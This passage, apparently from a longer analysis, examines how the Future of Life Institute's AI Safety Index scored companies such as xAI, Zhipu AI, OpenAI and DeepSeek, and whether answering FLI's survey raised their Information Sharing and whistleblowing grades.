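The two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, provide another clue because their entries in this domain are very similar. FLI recorded the same facts about their system prompts, their lack of a published specification for model behaviour, and the Chinese incident-reporting laws that apply to them. The main differences are that only Zhipu AI answered the survey, and that its leaders have signed statements about catastrophic risks from AI, while DeepSeek's leaders do not discuss the subject. Zhipu AI scored 1.0 in the domain and DeepSeek scored 0. Even if answering the survey explained this whole difference, it would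 have added only 0.17 to Zhipu AI's overall score.

In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed ways for each company to improve its scores with "relatively modest effort", but it did not include answering the survey.

Later grades do not show a clear reward for answering either. In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute raised the number of Information Sharing indicators to ten, which under equal weighting would cut the value of answering to 0.07 overall. Google DeepMind answered for the first time and fell from a B to a C in this domain, while DeepSeek did not answer and rose from an F to a C-. The July 2026 grades are more consistent with a reward, because Meta rose from a D- to a D+ when it began answering and xAI fell from a C to a D when it stopped. But the panel and the indicators had also changed since July 2025, so none of these movements can be attributed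 to the survey alone.

### The effect on whistleblowing scores

Answers mattered more where FLI had little other evidence. One of the five indicators in the Governance and Accountability domain was the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy. FLI rated 29 items, each from 0 to 10, grouped them into five areas and averaged the area scores. It used both public documents and survey answers, and gave 0 wherever it had no information. The table combines the results with the evidence FLI listed.

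| Company | Evidence | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published policy, reporting hotline, survey | 3.56 |
| Anthropic | Safety framework and a comment on how it was being carried out | 2.44 |
| Meta | Code of conduct, reporting hotline, harassment policy | 2.44 |
| xAI | Survey only | 2.32 |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct of its parent company | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek | None | 0 |
| Zhipu AI | None | 0 |

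For comparison, FLI gave 8.35 to ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems.

xAI would almost certainly have received 0 if it had not answered. Instead it came close to Anthropic and Meta and beat Google DeepMind, entirely on its own word about a policy that outsiders cannot read. It even had the highest average of any company for rules specific to AI safety, with 6.0 against Anthropic's 4.5 and OpenAI's 4.3. Zhipu AI had submitted a survey response too, but because it declined the part on whistleblowing, it scored no better here than DeepSeek.

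FLI's ratings did not always match xAI's survey answers. xAI got 5 out of 10 for protecting staff who report breaches of safety frameworks and policies, the same as OpenAI, although it had not ticked the box for breaches of its safety framework. It got 0 for protecting disclosure to the media, despite claiming to protect disclosure outside the company when there was an imminent risk of serious harm.

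OpenAI probably gained a little as well. It received 5 for the independence, expertise and resources of its investigators, and the details about outside experts and confidential advice came from its survey answers, not its published policy.

The effect on the domain grades is harder to see. Anthropic and Meta had the same whistleblowing score, but Anthropic got 3.7 for Governance and Accountability and Meta only 0.85. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, with nothing on whistleblowing, got 1.35 each, more than Meta or Google DeepMind. The reviewers gave considerable weight to lobbying and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for opposing AI safety laws. They also criticised Google DeepMind and Meta for past retaliation against employees. FLI found no public information about lobbying by the two Chinese companies and no whistleblowing cases at either. The lack of information therefore lowered these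 companies' scores in the whistleblowing analysis, but may have spared them criticism elsewhere in the domain.

The survey might have decided one place in the ranking by putting xAI ahead of Meta. xAI's overall lead of 0.17 equals about 1.05 points summed across the six domains. The survey would explain the whole lead if answering was worth 0.67 points in Information Sharing and xAI's whistleblowing answers added another 0.4 in Governance and Accountability. This is possible, but xAI also received credit in Governance and Accountability for Elon Musk's support of SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law.

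### Answers missing from the grading sheets

FLI said it had highlighted survey answers in the grading sheets wherever they were relevant to an indicator. It did this thoroughly for OpenAI, whose answers on testers' pay, access, time, publication rights, query limits and data storage all appear in the sheet on external testing. But FLI left out several claims by Zhipu AI and one by xAI.

| Subject | Survey answer | Grading sheet |
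|---|---|---|
| External pre-deployment testing | Zhipu AI: commissioned | "None reported" |
| Fine-tuning a model for dangerous tasks as a test | Zhipu AI: done in at least three areas | "No tests reported" |
| Safeguards for internal deployment | Zhipu AI: five in place | "None found" |
| Safeguards for internal deployment | xAI: logging | "None found" |
| Policy of notifying authorities of an unacceptable risk | Zhipu AI: yes, a regulator | No company commitment listed |
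| Safety framework | Zhipu AI: published | Not published |

FLI was right not to accept the last claim, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. The grade for having no framework was an F, and Zhipu AI got an F. FLI probably also had good reason to leave out the external tests, which Zhipu AI may only have planned, because the indicator depends on who the testers are and how independently they can work.

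FLI's omission of the internal safeguards is harder to defend. The indicator covers measures to detect and stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions during internal use. Zhipu AI had ticked a box for one such measure, analysing all internal use for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". FLI's rules for the indicator exclude general statements about monitoring that lack technical details, thresholds or timelines, which may be why it ignored the ticks. But the survey question consisted mainly of tick boxes, so a company that answered it in the expected way would not meet those rules. FLI was also far less strict about whistleblowing, where it gave xAI up to 10 points for ticks about a private policy. Entering the safeguards and marking them as unverified would have been more consistent.

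The reviewers received the full survey responses along with the grading sheets, so they could see any answer a sheet left out. FLI had promised the companies that the panel would consider these responses. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, however, so outsiders cannot tell how much any answer counted.

The scores give only hints of how Zhipu AI's answers counted. It got exactly 0 in Existential Safety, the domain that includes internal safeguards, so every reviewer who graded it there gave it an F despite its five safeguards and its unpublished plan for controlling human-level AI. In Risk Assessment, where xAI and DeepSeek both got 0, it scored 0.35, so at least one reviewer gave it more than an F. That reviewer may have believed the claim about external tests or given credit for the one page on safety evaluations in Zhipu AI's technical report.

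### Objections to the method

Google DeepMind complained that FLI had missed much of its work when grading it in July 2025. A spokesperson told The Guardian that the company's approach to safety "extends well beyond what's captured". This is a real problem, because a company that gets 0 wherever information is missing gets no more credit for good practice it keeps private than for bad practice.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges the problem and says it chose indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. It left out subjects on which companies disclose too little, such as spending to protect model weights from theft. This makes the comparison fairer but narrower. OpenAI used the survey's last text box to describe its security work, which had no indicator. FLI advises readers to treat the index as "one input among many".

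The objection is weak for the Information Sharing grades, because that domain is partly meant to measure secrecy. It is much stronger for Governance and Accountability. Google DeepMind's score of 1.54 for whistleblowing was based on what its parent company had published, and that autumn Google DeepMind described far better rules in its survey answers. In December, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic had "improved governance and accountability mechanisms" by sharing details of their whistleblowing policies. Sharing those details gave FLI more information but did not improve the policies themselves. Google DeepMind's grade in the domain rose from a D to a C-, while Anthropic's fell from an A- to a B-, so better information did not guarantee a better grade.

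Companies have said little else about their grades. After the December edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated message.

Missing information is an even bigger problem for the two Chinese companies. Corporate culture and regulation differ, and FLI says language barriers may also have affected its research. It calls its method "rather Western-centric". The grading sheets mention Chinese rules, including a government-supervised security assessment that public AI services must pass, but FLI asked reviewers to apply the same standards everywhere and made no numerical adjustment. FLI's caveats are a good reason not to read the two overall Fs as a straightforward comparison with American companies.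 They are a weaker excuse for Zhipu AI's F on safety frameworks, since the company had promised to publish one.

In the whistleblowing analysis, a company could not score lower by answering honestly than by saying nothing, because saying nothing already got 0. xAI admitted that its staff could not report anonymously and received 0 for that point, the same as DeepSeek. xAI also admitted that it had commissioned no external tests of Grok 3, and both companies received 0 for Risk Assessment as a whole.

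An admission could still give reviewers something to criticise. OpenAI said in the survey that its testers worked under non-disclosure agreements, and FLI copied this into the grading sheet. The panel objected that such agreements limit how much assurance the tests provide. But it made the same criticism of Anthropic, which had not answered, so staying silent did not prevent it. OpenAI also scored 2.2 for Risk Assessment, compared with 1.8 for Google DeepMind, which had disclosed almost nothing about its external testers. FLI listed the extra detail on external testing as one of OpenAI's strengths.

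An honest answer could score lower than a flattering one. OpenAI acknowledged that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements place some restrictions on staff raising safety concerns, and it received 7 out of 10. xAI said it had no such restrictions and received 10. FLI calls its inability to check such statements "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved", but it publishes the answers, so employees and outside testers can at least contradict false ones.

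The grades also depend on who does the grading. Axios points out that several members of the July 2026 panel share serious concerns about advanced AI, and that FLI has long campaigned on the subject. Three of the panellists Axios names, Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, had also graded the companies in July 2025. FLI concedes that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably influence their judgements, and that letting them choose how to weight indicators may make the grades inconsistent. A company deciding whether to answer therefore cannot know in advance how much its answers will count.
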